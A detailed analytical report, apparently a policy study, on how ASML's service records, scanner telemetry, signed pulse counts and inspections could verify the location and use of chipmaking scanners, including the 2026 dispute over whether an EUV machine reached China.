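| Upgrade | Fitting new hardware or software | The new configuration and what it can do |
| Relocation or removal | Dismantling, packing and sometimes reinstalling | Departure date, missing modules and, if ASML reinstalls the machine, its new address |

Running hours would be particularly useful for checking machines that a fab has declared idle, because a reading that is normal for a scanner in production would stand out on an idle one. For example, an "idle" immersion scanner that had run for 2,000 hours since the engineer's last visit could have done the exposures for about 16,000 finished 7 nm wafers, at 275 wafers an hour and 34 exposures per finished wafer.

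ASML learns about removals less reliably. It sells a relocation service that includes planning, engineers and special tool rental, and it buys back some old machines to refurbish and resell. But its standard terms don't commit it to buying machines back, and an owner can hire someone else to take a scanner apart. ASML might then not learn of the removal until the next owner asked for parts.

Long-serving engineers could help with the first inventory, when inspectors try to trace machines that left their original fabs years ago. Teun Dingemans, who has worked for ASML for 18 years, says the first machine he installed is still making chips. But such knowledge is becoming scarcer. ASML says that 52% of its employees have been there for less than five years, and that it loses expertise on its oldest machines as engineers retire.

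An engineer can repair a scanner without knowing whose chips it prints. Wafers travel in closed carriers, and engineers can check a machine with test wafers and test masks. Applications specialists learn more about the product because they gather information about what the customer wants to make. They may know how fine a layer's lines are and how precisely that layer has to align with the one below. But a phone processor and an AI accelerator made with the same 7 nm process can have the same requirements, so even these specialists might not be able to tell them apart.

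### Engineers compared with inspectors

ASML says that thousands of its engineers provide service every day, on site or remotely. If only 1,000 of them entered a fab on each of 250 working days, they would make 250,000 entries a year, about 86 times the roughly 2,900 inspections the IAEA carries out annually.

Engineers also know the machines better than any inspector could. An engineer replacing a part would notice a dummy or a stripped shell that might fool an inspector who only reads serial numbers.

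Unlike inspectors, ASML's service engineers have no right to choose what they see. They come by appointment to work on a particular machine, and they have no right to count the others or ask about an empty space on the floor. A fab could cancel maintenance on a scanner it planned to remove, or keep an undeclared scanner in a hall that ASML's staff never enter. Service reports would therefore be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors, who could pick machines that engineers had not seen recently.

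### Scanners that ASML rarely sees

Every new scanner comes with a 12-month warranty that covers labour and most parts. At the end of 2025, this would have applied to roughly the 89 immersion machines that CTS counts as delivered to Chinese-owned fabs that year, about a quarter of its total of 343. After the warranty ends, what ASML sees depends on which service arrangement the customer buys. The table below shows the arrangements ASML lists, with an estimate in the last column of how much each would reveal.

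| Arrangement | What ASML provides | What it would probably see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-service agreement | Support throughout the contract | Most maintenance and repairs |
| Limited manpower or other labour agreement | A set amount or type of labour | The jobs that the fab hands over |
| Parts agreement | Parts, or a guarantee that they will be available | Orders, and any old parts that come back |
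| Single purchase order | One job or one part | That job or part |
| Light-source maintenance charged by use | Upkeep of the light source, with a bill each month for the pulses it has fired | How heavily the fab uses the machine |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |

ASML also trains fabs' own engineers to find faults and maintain machines, at centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan. A fab with enough trained staff may need only parts from ASML. A parts order is much weaker evidence than a visit, because the fab could order a part for a declared scanner and fit it to an undeclared one.

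Requiring the fab to send back the old part would make this harder. ASML already identifies and checks returned parts before reusing them, and reports reusing 90% of them by value. But this figure excludes its repair centres in Beijing, Hwaseong and Wilton, where ASML says it wants to improve its data. A verification body that relied on returned parts would need better records from Beijing in particular.

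A long gap between orders could also be a warning. Suppose a fab orders parts for each scanner at random intervals that average two months. The chance that a working scanner goes t months without an order is then e^(−t/2), which is 5% for six months. Among 343 scanners, about 17 would go six months without an order by chance, few enough for inspectors to check easily. However, a fab that had secretly moved a scanner could avoid a gap by continuing to order parts for it, and could use those parts to keep it running.

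Some scanners run without any help from ASML. The company reports that 95% of the machines it sold in the past 30 years were still active at the end of 2025. It calculated this by assuming that 33% of the machines it no longer services are still running. If all the machines it does service count as active, the inactive 5% are two-thirds of the unserviced machines, which therefore make up about 7.5% of all those sold. Since ASML services 5,000 machines, this implies that about 400 are unserviced, of which roughly 130 are still running. ASML's use of a flat percentage suggests that it doesn't know which of the unserviced machines are running.

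Most of these are probably old DUV machines. ASML gives approximate numbers for its older families:

| Family | Machines |
| --- | --- |
| PAS 5500, introduced in the early 1990s | 1,800 |
| TWINSCAN AT | 200 |
| TWINSCAN XT | 2,000 |
| TWINSCAN NXT:1950 to NXT:1980 (immersion) | 1,000 |

Poor coverage of the PAS 5500 wouldn't matter much to an agreement on AI chips, because the machine is too imprecise to make those chips. ASML has also promised to support it until at least 2035. According to ASML's *US Customer Support at a glance*, the engineers who look after refurbished machines "run their own shop" and serve start-ups as well as very large companies. A start-up with one old scanner probably sees an engineer much less often than a large fab does.

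The 1,000 NXT machines are more important. They include the NXT:1980i, which can print AI chips, and many are old enough to be out of warranty or to have changed owners. According to the CTS figures, Chinese-owned fabs imported more than a quarter of the NXT machines. ASML's promises of support are also subject to export controls. A government that stops ASML from servicing these scanners would also lose the engineers' reports.

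### Secrecy and local staff

Fabs let ASML's engineers in to fix machines, and may object if those engineers start reporting to an international body. If a service contract obliges ASML to keep what it sees confidential, reporting it would be a breach, so the countries in the agreement would have to pass laws that override such clauses. This would be easier if the reports contained only facts that the fab already had to declare for the register, since they would then reveal very little new information about an honest fab.

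Engineers who live under the law of the country they report on are in a harder position. Across ASML, 72% of employees are nationals of the country they work in. ASML gives no separate figure for service staff in China, but if the proportion is similar there, most of them are Chinese. An engineer who reported a missing scanner could be exposing a breach by his own government, which might treat the report as a crime.

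It would be safer not to leave the decision to the engineer. He would record each job as usual, and ASML's head office would automatically send the required details to the verification body, so nobody in the fab would have to accuse anyone. The host government could still block the records or pressure an engineer to falsify them. Blocking them would be obvious within weeks, because reports from the whole country would stop. A false record would be harder to spot, though it would have to match the parts ASML had shipped and the work it had billed.

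### What ASML would have to report

A service report would need only the scanner's serial number and position, the date and type of visit, the serial numbers of any listed modules that engineers fitted or removed, and whether the machine could print when they left. Running hours are commercially sensitive, so ASML should report them only for machines that the fab has declared idle or stored. Engineers shouldn't have to describe other companies' tools or look for undeclared scanners. If they had to, fabs would restrict their movements, and the body would lose some of what engineers learn during ordinary work.

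ASML should also report visits that didn't take place, telling the body within a week if a fab cancelled maintenance or refused to let engineers see a machine. Every three months, ASML could also list the scanners it had neither visited nor supplied with parts for six months. One visit a month to each of the 343 machines in the CTS count would produce about 4,100 service reports a year, which a small office could handle. Nikon would need the same duty for its immersion scanners.

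The reporting duty would resemble two in nuclear safeguards. States report their exports of nuclear equipment, and enrichment plants submit "mailbox" declarations that they cannot retract. If ASML couldn't retract its reports either, a fab couldn't persuade the company to change one after learning that inspectors were coming.

ASML already collects some of the evidence for its accounts. When it bills for a single maintenance job, it records the revenue only after the customer has signed for the work, so both sides have confirmed the job took place. Under a fixed-price service contract, it spreads the revenue evenly over the term without needing proof of each visit. The financial records are therefore least informative for fabs with full-service agreements, which engineers probably visit most often. The body would have to use the service records themselves.

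ASML's published figure for machines still active is the closest thing to a public report on the installed base, but it is a single worldwide percentage based partly on an assumption, and ASML expects to stop publishing it. An agreement would have to require the underlying list, with each machine's serial number and the date ASML last had evidence that the machine was in place.

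## The data a scanner records, and the remote shut-off reported for Taiwan

Between service visits, a scanner records data about its operation, and ASML can receive some of this data over a remote link. A verification body could use this telemetry to check on machines every day instead of every few weeks. The link can also carry commands to the scanner, and ASML can reportedly switch off the EUV scanners in Taiwan remotely.

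### What a scanner records

A scanner has to measure itself constantly to place each layer within a few nanometres of the one below. It stores many of these measurements so that engineers can trace faults later. ASML (2023) says one EUV machine produces about 4.5 terabytes of data a day, and counts about 1,500 sensors that capture imaging data. In ASML's *Our business strategy*, technology chief Marco Pieters gives a figure of more than 100,000 actuators and sensors, which presumably includes every motor and valve.

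Inspectors would need very little of this data. The logs' contents vary by model, but the table below lists the main kinds of record that could help.

| Record | Why the scanner keeps it | What an inspector could learn | Commercial sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers and fields exposed | To track production | How much the machine has printed | High |
| Light-source pulses or running hours | To predict wear | The least time for which the source has run | Medium |
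| Dose, the light energy that reaches each part of the wafer | To keep line widths constant | That exposures took place, and something about the process | High |
| Alignment and focus | To match each layer to the last | Whether a wafer already carried earlier layers | High |
| Alarms | To find faults | Stoppages, power cuts and opened panels | Medium |
| Part serial numbers | To plan repairs | Whether someone has swapped a module | Low, since the register would already list the main modules |

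None of these records contains a picture of the chip. A scanner can read an identification code on each mask, but the fab decides which pattern goes with which code. An inspector with the complete logs could therefore work out how many wafers a machine had exposed, but not whether they were for phones or AI accelerators.

### What leaves the fab

ASML has used a network called secureWISE since 2005, according to *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), a presentation by an ASML system engineer. The network connects fabs with their equipment suppliers. Telit Cinterion, which used to own secureWISE, describes it in *Dashboards and Real-Time Analysis of Entire Installed Tool Base* as a private network that nobody can reach from the internet. The American software company PDF Solutions agreed to buy secureWISE in 2025 and said that more than 100 equipment suppliers used it to connect to their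 machines in over 190 fabs.

Most of a scanner's data probably never leaves the building. The 314 EUV machines in use would produce about 1.4 petabytes a day at 4.5 terabytes each, or more than 500 petabytes a year. PDF Solutions says its whole network, for all suppliers, handles "multiple petabytes" annually. Even ten petabytes, all from EUV machines, would be only about 2% of what those machines produce. Compression could make the true share higher, but ASML clearly works from only part of the data.

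That selection is still enough to follow a machine's condition. Gerhardt says that lithography equipment needs round-the-clock performance monitoring, and that ASML can download files on request or on a schedule. Edison Alameda, an ASML support engineer in Arizona, reviews data from EUV machines remotely while colleagues work on them in the fab. ASML reports that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest type of EUV machine by the end of 2025, so it receives at least some production totals, either over the link or directly from customers. The company says it can't access customers' proprietary data, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Chipmakers and a verification body would have to agree whether a wafer count is proprietary.

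A pulse count might be easier to agree on, and it requires very little data. If each of the 343 immersion scanners in the CTS count sent one kilobyte a day, containing its serial numbers, the time and the reading, the daily total would be 343 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

### DUV machines and the link

Gerhardt says the link supports all of ASML's equipment, not only EUV machines. In 1999, ASML employee Jurgen Zijlstra began looking for a way to connect machines remotely, and he introduced the network to customers in 2005 or 2006, according to *Jurgen Zijlstra*, a speaker profile from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. ASML didn't release its first prototype EUV system until 2010, so the first scanners on the network must have been DUV machines.

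The number of DUV scanners in China that use the network is harder to establish. PDF Solutions claims that the network is present in "virtually every 300-millimeter factory in the world", and SEMI's *secureWISE, LLC*, a directory entry from before the sale, puts the share at over 90%. Immersion scanners are used in such factories. China almost certainly has more than a tenth of these factories, so if the claims are right, some Chinese fabs must be on the network. But these are a seller's claims, and a fab could connect its etching machines to the network without connecting its scanners.

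Some DUV scanners in China therefore probably send data to ASML, but there is no public count, and it may not be all 343. In 2026 ASML said it could detect any loss of connection, but Jacobs reports this claim only for the EUV fleet. An agreement that relied on telemetry would have to require fabs to connect their immersion scanners. It would also need a separate arrangement for Chinese-made machines, because their operators have no reason to send data to ASML.

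### The shut-off reported in 2024

In May 2024, unnamed people told Bloomberg that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg Law published the opening of the report as *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), and the Bangkok Post published a fuller version.

Two of the sources said US officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion, and that when the Dutch government met ASML about the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The sources said the shut-off would act as a "kill switch". According to the report, it applied to EUV machines, and ASML could force it as part of their regular servicing and updates.

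ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, as the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* also reports. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments didn't respond. The claim of a remote shut-off therefore rests on two anonymous accounts of what ASML told a government. Neither explains how the shut-off works, and *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) noted that the method was unclear.

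The claim about TSMC may refer to the company's own ability to stop its scanners. Mark Liu, then its chairman, had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable", but did not say how. Under some service contracts, ASML's customers do part of the routine maintenance and have access to the machines' systems. A company with that access and its own staff in the building can stop its scanners without help from the Netherlands.

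ASML has since said more about its online connection to the machines, but not about a shut-off. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML claimed in 2026 to monitor its EUV machines online. This would let the company notice a problem, but not necessarily stop a machine. Gerhardt's presentation is more useful here because it distinguishes monitoring a machine from stopping it.

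| Function of the link | What ASML can do | Condition Gerhardt mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File downloads | Copy data from the machine | None |
| Web access | Run automated performance monitoring | None |
| Remote screen | See what the operator sees, or take control | Control only after the operator approves |
| Commands | Send instructions to the equipment | The commands must be "authorized" |

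The first two rows cover monitoring. ASML could plausibly use the other two to stop a machine, though Gerhardt doesn't mention stopping one or say who has to authorise a command. An operator in an occupied fab could refuse to hand over control, or soldiers could cut the cable before ASML sent a command. The remote shut-off that the sources describe is consistent with the link ASML has, but it remains unconfirmed.

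For a shut-off to work even after someone cut the cable, the scanner would have to stop by itself unless ASML regularly renewed its permission to run. The 2024 report instead describes a shut-off that ASML triggers remotely. Chipmakers would have good reason to resist a renewal requirement, since a long network failure could stop their production.

A verification body needs only to monitor. If Chinese fabs believed that the same link could be used against them in a crisis, they would have a strong motive to unplug their scanners, and the body would lose its data. It could avoid this by collecting readings through a device whose hardware can only send data out of the fab. The body could then no longer request more detail from a scanner remotely, so inspectors would have to collect it on site. That seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of a link that no government could use to stop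 a fab.

### Catching an idle scanner by its pulse count

The argon fluoride (ArF) laser in an immersion scanner fires in short pulses. The pulses wear out the laser's parts, and ASML bills some customers by the number fired, so both the fab and ASML already have reasons to count them accurately.

An ArF laser that fires 6,000 times a second (6 kHz) produces 21.6 million pulses an hour. Suppose a fab declares a scanner idle, and at the next reading its counter has risen by 10.8 billion:

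10.8 billion ÷ 21.6 million per hour = 500 hours

If the laser's maximum pulse rate is 6 kHz, it must have fired for at least 500 hours. The scanner would have been working for much longer, because the laser pauses while the stage moves between fields and while wafers are swapped. Assuming 300 pulses per field and 90 fields per wafer, each pass of a wafer through the scanner uses 27,000 pulses, so the 10.8 billion pulses would be enough for 400,000 passes. At 275 wafers an hour, these would take about 1,450 hours, or two months of continuous work.

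At 34 exposures per finished 7 nm wafer, 400,000 passes could produce about 11,800 wafers, or 350,000 good large dies at 30 per wafer. An inspector who multiplied 500 hours by the scanner's hourly speed would estimate about 4,000 wafers and miss almost two-thirds of the possible output.

A counter can rise for innocent reasons. Engineers fire the laser to test and adjust it, and a fab may have fitted a used light source that already had billions of pulses on its counter. Inspectors can rule out a swap by checking the light source's serial number. The parties would need to set an allowance for testing. On the same assumptions, each finished wafer takes about 918,000 pulses, so an allowance of 100 million pulses a month could hide at most 109 wafers, or roughly 3,300 dies. Testing on that scale would take less than five hours a month, so it could not explain 500 hours.

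The same method works for EUV, but the conversion from pulses to hours is different. ASML's latest commercial EUV sources fire 60,000 times a second, or 216 million times an hour, so 10.8 billion pulses would take only 50 hours. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a source that fires 100,000 times a second, which would take 30 hours. Inspectors would therefore need to know which source a machine had at the time, which they could look up in the register's entries for modules and upgrades.

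A pulse count is much less useful for a scanner that the fab has declared as running. Inspectors would expect the count to rise, and couldn't tell from it how many pulses were used to make undeclared chips.

### Making a log count as evidence

The example so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the counter. But the fab has the scanner in its own building, and often has trained engineers who can open it, so a verification body couldn't accept an accusation or a denial based on an unprotected count.

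One remedy is to sign each reading at the source. A digital signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't been changed. The secret key would sit in a tamper-resistant chip next to the pulse counter. Every message would contain the serial numbers of the scanner and light source, the time, the reading and a message number. The messages would be numbered in sequence, so a deleted message would leave a gap.

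The existing network has other protections. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Data Sheet* lists double encryption, role-based permissions and activity logs. These protect data in transit and show who had access to it, but they don't show that a reading was correct when it entered the network. Scanners already in use would probably need a new signing device, fitted by an engineer and sealed by an inspector. A signature would prove only that the device had sent the number, so someone would still have to check, at installation and at later visits, that the device was counting real pulses.

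Tampering with old records is easier to detect if the fab, ASML and the verification body each store every signed message on arrival. If the fab later edits its copy, that copy will no longer match the other two. The network's operator could keep a further copy. SEMI describes Telit, which ran the network before the sale, as the "de-facto neutral third party" in arranging suppliers' access to their customers' machines. But the Chinese government may not consider the network's new American owner neutral in a dispute with the United States. Extra copies also can't reveal a reading that was false from the start, since they will all contain the same error.

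To detect a false reading, inspectors need evidence that doesn't come from the counter. Electricity use is a good candidate, because a meter on the scanner's supply can be separate from the machine's software. An idle scanner also uses power to keep its temperature stable, so inspectors would look for the extra power it draws when printing. They would also need to know the scanner's model. ASML says the energy an EUV machine uses for each wafer pass has fallen by 57% since 2018, so the electricity needed for 100 passes in 2018 would now be enough for about 230.

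Replaced parts offer another check. Suppose a laser component normally lasts 30 billion pulses, and a fab wears out two in six months while the counter rises by only five billion. Either the components were faulty or the counter missed most of the pulses. ASML could examine the old parts for wear if the fab returned them. A cheat would have to falsify the counter, the electricity record and the parts consistently, and other people would hold some of that evidence.

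### When a scanner goes silent

A scanner that stops sending data may have left the fab, but many ordinary events could also explain the gap, such as a power cut, a failed network card or a software update. ASML's *Data science jobs* describes the datasets its analysts work with as "almost always incomplete".

The length of a scanner's outage is more informative than the fact that it lost its connection. Suppose each of the 343 immersion scanners loses its connection once a year through ordinary faults, for an average of one day. The verification body would see nearly one outage a day, almost all of them innocent. If these outages end at random, the chance that one lasts longer than t days is e^(−t), or about 0.09% for a week. Ordinary faults would then cause an outage of more than a week only about once every three years across the whole fleet, so inspectors could visit every time one lasted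 that long. A fault in a fab's own network would disconnect all its scanners together, and the body should treat that as one outage.

In a week without contact, an immersion scanner could make enough exposures for about 1,400 finished wafers. Its pulse counter would keep running, though, and the first message after the connection returned would include all the pulses fired in the meantime. When one camera's recording was destroyed at Karaj, nobody could recover the footage, whereas a cumulative counter needs only one good reading at the end. That reading can't be trusted if someone damaged or replaced the counter during the outage, so inspectors should examine the counter after any long loss of contact.

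Regular signed readings show that the signing device is working and connected, but not that the whole machine is still in place. The projection optics could be in another building, or a thief could take the light source and its signing device together and keep sending valid messages from somewhere else. The body would therefore still need its quarterly count of machines and modules, and could use telemetry to help decide which fabs to visit sooner.

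Telemetry is least useful for retired machines, because no one expects them to send data. If the 26 decommissioned EUV machines are no longer connected, the only way to confirm that they are still where their owners left them is to check in person.

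## The 2026 dispute over whether an EUV machine reached China

In 2026 the US government suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, and ASML responded by claiming to know where every EUV machine was, including the retired ones. No EUV machine should be in China, because the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale there at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure, according to IO+, and has not allowed one since. ASML's list of its EUV machines is the closest thing to a working global register of scanners, but nobody outside the company is known to have checked it.

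### The allegation and the replies

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, met ASML's leaders in April 2026 to discuss matters including the company's plans to invest in the United States. He also told them he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. Afterwards, he and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, wrote positively about the conversation on LinkedIn but didn't mention EUV.

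In private, ASML went into crisis mode. It wrote a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and circulated it in Washington. Bloomberg saw the document and reported the dispute on 19 June, in an article that also appeared as the Hindustan Times' *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned*. ASML made three claims in it:

- 314 EUV machines are in operation, 26 have been decommissioned, and none is in China.
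- ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity".
- Customers "cannot remove, transport and relocate EUV systems without ASML involvement".

Senior US officials, speaking anonymously, also told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China both components that could go into EUV machines and special equipment for transporting the machines. They refused several requests for proof, saying it was too sensitive, and wouldn't say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine. When Bloomberg asked why the government hadn't punished anyone if it had such evidence, they declined to comment.

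ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Read literally, this denial doesn't cover everything the officials alleged. A frame for lifting an EUV machine isn't used in the machine, and a part that fits both DUV and EUV scanners may not count as specially designed for EUV. The statement also covers only ASML's own shipments, but The Economist reports that some experts think parts could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. However, a company spokesperson rejected the allegations as a whole, so the wording may just be loose. A verification body would have asked ASML for a list of what it had shipped.

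It isn't clear how much Lutnick was alleging. Bloomberg reported that a machine "may have made its way into China", while *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) says Washington believed one could be operating there. The article adds that the United States had voiced such suspicions before without producing evidence. People briefed on the claim told The Economist it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had gone to China, and some suspected that the real complaint was about ASML's DUV exports, most of which are legal.

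The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on the day of Bloomberg's report that any investigation would be a matter for Dutch customs and that the government had taken no action. On 2 July he told The Economist that the government was not investigating the allegation. The next day, civil servants preparing his answers to parliament called the contents of Bloomberg's article "geruchten" (rumours) in an internal note (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen*, 2026). In his answers of 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), Sjoerdsma wrote that the authorities act when they have reason to, and that they currently had none. He declined to say whether the United States had shared any evidence. He also declined to assess ASML's statement, so his answers don't amount to a Dutch endorsement of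 ASML's list.

The Economist thought the dispute might die down, especially if the United States did not share its evidence. In December, Congress was considering whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would make allies match American controls on chipmaking tools. A scandal involving the head of Nvidia had given the act new momentum, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

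### Detecting a lost connection

ASML's claim about lost connections is believable for a machine in use. Moving an EUV scanner would keep it offline for months, and ordinary faults almost never last that long. A thief could try to send false data in the meantime, but ASML's engineers visit EUV machines often and would find the scanner missing on their next visit.

Outsiders can't see any of this. A list of long outages would have been enough for US officials to test the claim, so ASML didn't need to reveal production data. If each of the 314 machines loses its connection once a year for an average of one day, as assumed earlier for DUV scanners, an outage of more than a week would happen by chance only once every three or four years across all of them. Planned upgrades and repairs would add more long outages. For each one, ASML could have given the dates, the cause and the name of someone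 at the fab who could confirm that the machine was still there.

### Moving an EUV scanner

The claim that customers can't move a machine without ASML rests on how difficult the job is. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). The newest type weighs 165 tonnes, according to a caption published by News.at. A machine has around 100,000 parts and travels in sections in special containers (Centrum.cz, *USA obvinily nejcennější firmu Evropy, že propašovala zakázaný stroj do Číny*).

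The destination has to be prepared long before the machine leaves its old fab. The new owner needs a floor that barely vibrates, space below it for the laser and pumps, roughly a megawatt of electricity, cooling water, and hydrogen to keep tin off the mirrors. Builders and the power company would know that someone was preparing for a large machine. The gas supplier might guess which kind, although fabs also use hydrogen for other processes.

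Engineers at the old fab measure the scanner's performance to compare with results after the move. They then switch off the laser, drain the tin, flush out the hydrogen and fill the vacuum chamber with clean, dry gas. ASML would see the data stop. The fab's planners would notice at once, because losing a machine that exposes 220 wafers an hour leaves a gap of up to 5,280 exposures a day in their schedule.

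The engineers then separate the machine into modules, using lifting frames built for each one, and seal every module in clean wrapping. A little moisture or a hard knock could ruin mirrors that took months to make, so the crates need temperature control and devices that record shocks. US officials presumably meant lifting frames and crates like these when they referred to transport equipment. If China had them, it would have one less reason to need ASML's help, but it would still need help for other reasons, including software and experience.

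Hauliers, airlines, insurers and customs officers in two countries would all handle the paperwork for a normal shipment of 40 containers. A single container would attract much less attention. It would average 4.5 tonnes before packaging (180 tonnes divided by 40), an ordinary load that a smuggler could label as other factory equipment. But if the smuggler sent one container a week, the last would leave nine months after the first, and inspectors making quarterly counts would have visited the old fab about three times by then.

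In the new fab, engineers reassemble the modules, pump the air out of the chamber and align the laser with the falling droplets of tin. They then adjust the optics and print test wafers until focus and overlay are good enough for production. An amateur crew would probably fail at this last stage, called requalification. ASML's engineers normally do the work, but some of its former engineers now live in China, where Reuters reported that a team of them had built a prototype EUV machine. A customer might therefore manage the move without ASML if it could hire enough ASML-trained engineers.

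A thief might also accept a machine that never prints again, because engineers could still use it to copy the design. An American official worried about technology transfer would therefore have reason to care about even a badly damaged EUV scanner. For an agreement that limits chip production, the damage would matter more than the theft, at least until someone repaired the machine.

### Moving an immersion scanner

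Unlike an EUV machine, an immersion scanner has no vacuum chamber, molten tin or hydrogen supply. Its projection lens travels as a sealed unit, and its laser is in a separate cabinet. The machine probably weighs a few tens of tonnes, which several trucks can carry. Companies other than ASML move these scanners commercially, since used ones can be legally bought and sold. A Chinese fab that already runs immersion scanners also has a suitable floor and the right supplies, and may have room for another machine.

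The times below are estimates for an experienced crew and could easily be wrong by half.

| Step | EUV | Immersion DUV | Who would learn of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the new floor | 6 to 12 months | A few weeks where a similar scanner once stood | Builders and the power company; for EUV, the gas supplier too |
| Final test and shutdown | 1 week | 1 to 3 days | The fab's staff, and ASML if the machine is connected |
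| Dismantling and packing | 4 to 8 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | The fab's staff, the movers and any camera at the equipment door |
| Transport | 1 to 2 weeks | Up to 1 week | Hauliers and insurers; airlines and customs if the machine goes abroad |
| Reinstallation | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 4 weeks | The new fab's staff, and anyone who supplies missing parts |
| Requalification | 1 to 2 months | 2 to 4 weeks | The new fab's staff, and ASML if it does the work |
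| Total, with the floor ready | About 4 to 9 months | About 6 to 11 weeks | |

Borders matter even more than weight. Every EUV machine that ASML has declared is outside China, so a smuggler would have to get one through customs, and any EUV shipment to China would be illegal. But hundreds of immersion scanners are already in China, and moving one from Shanghai to Shenzhen requires no customs declaration. Everyone who sees it leave or arrive lives under Chinese law. ASML might find out only when the new owner ordered a part or asked for an engineer.

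A quarterly count would still catch a missing EUV scanner before it could print anything, but it would have less margin with an immersion scanner. If a fab removed one the day after inspectors left, the machine could be working elsewhere after six weeks, about seven weeks before the next count. On a line with too few scanners and partly finished wafers already waiting, it could help complete around 200,000 large dies in that time, based on the earlier estimate of 125,000 a month. Inspectors could close most of this gap with a camera at the equipment door, or by visiting within days whenever an immersion scanner went offline for more than a week.

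A missing immersion machine is also easier to explain away. Its owner could say that it had gone for refurbishment or to a sister plant, and this would often be true. If the register did not require 14 days' notice of every move, inspectors would have to investigate each ordinary sale as a possible theft.

### The count of 340

ASML's figures of 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned add up to 340, the number The Economist says ASML has produced. Inspectors would want the totals to match like this, since the machines can be counted one by one.

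ASML's count may even be too neat, because some machines should be neither in operation nor decommissioned. The blog post *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026) puts planned EUV shipments for the year at more than 60, or about five a month. If a machine takes three to six months to go from ASML's factory to regular production, 15 to 30 should be in crates or partly assembled at any time. A photograph published with Liu's article shows one of these at imec, a Belgian research centre, in March 2026. ASML may have counted such machines as operating or left them out of the 340. Either would be innocent, but not knowing how 15 to 30 machines were counted is a large gap when the dispute is about one machine.

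An outsider could check the total of roughly 340 against the EUV sales in ASML's annual reports, which would expose a large error. But a single machine is only 0.3% of the total, and the sum could change by more than that depending on whether early prototypes are included or which year a December shipment is assigned to. The count also went out of date almost immediately. At five shipments a month, the total would be close to 380 by the end of 2026, and the same blog post forecasts around 80 more deliveries in 2027.

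### The 26 retired machines

ASML has not published the models, owners or locations of the 26 decommissioned machines. Many are probably early models, since ASML's first EUV machines were too slow for mass production. A fab that retires such a machine might store it, strip it for spares, return it to ASML or scrap it. According to The Economist, ASML says it knows the exact location of all 340 machines, including the retired ones, which suggests that at least some of the 26 still exist in some form.

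ASML's other two claims offer little reassurance about retired scanners, which send no data and need no maintenance visits. If a retired scanner is in storage, someone has already dismantled and packed it, perhaps with ASML's help, so a thief could skip the most delicate part of the move. Its absence also wouldn't interrupt production. If EUV parts did reach China, a retired machine is a more plausible source than a working one.

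Even an outdated machine that processed only 50 wafers an hour could produce about 613,000 large dies a year, if the earlier assumptions for an EUV scanner otherwise held. That is enough for roughly 300,000 accelerators with two dies each, provided that the thief could get the machine working again and had the rest of a fab.

The risk depends on what happened to the mirrors. If ASML destroyed them and kept proof, the machine is no longer a concern. If it reused them in other scanners, the register should list each set under its new machine. If a complete set is in a warehouse, it needs a seal and regular checks. US officials could sensibly have started with the 26 machines, because a small team could examine all of them in a few weeks.

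### Why ASML's records could not clear it

ASML's list is good evidence if the suspicion is that a customer moved a machine without telling ASML, because the company has good data and would not have been involved. It is weaker evidence if ASML is suspected of secretly selling the machine, since the company would then be supplying evidence about its own conduct.

| Possible explanation | What ASML's records could show | Who else could check |
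| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer or thief moved a machine | A long outage and missed maintenance | Anyone who visits the machine's declared position |
| ASML secretly sold a machine | Nothing reliable, since ASML could have altered them | Customers, customs officers and the makers of major parts |
| EUV parts came from a supplier or a retired machine | Very little, because the list counts whole machines | Suppliers, and inspectors who read module serial numbers |
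| China built its own machine | Nothing | Intelligence agencies, or inspectors in China |

A short calculation shows how little a document from a suspect can prove. Imagine an official who believes there is a 5% chance that ASML is hiding the loss of one of its 340 machines. An innocent ASML would certainly publish a list with nothing missing. A guilty one would very probably do the same, say 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the official's estimate after reading the list should be:

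(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 1) = 4.8%

The list barely changes the probability that ASML is guilty. Now suppose that independent inspectors visit all 340 declared positions, that they would notice a missing machine 90% of the time, and that they report none missing. If ASML is guilty, its chance of passing falls from 95% to 10%, so 0.05 × 0.95 becomes 0.05 × 0.1 in both the numerator and the denominator. The starting probability that ASML is innocent stays at 0.95. The probability of guilt is then 0.5%. The inspection is more informative because, although the inspectors would check the same list, ASML wouldn't control what they report.

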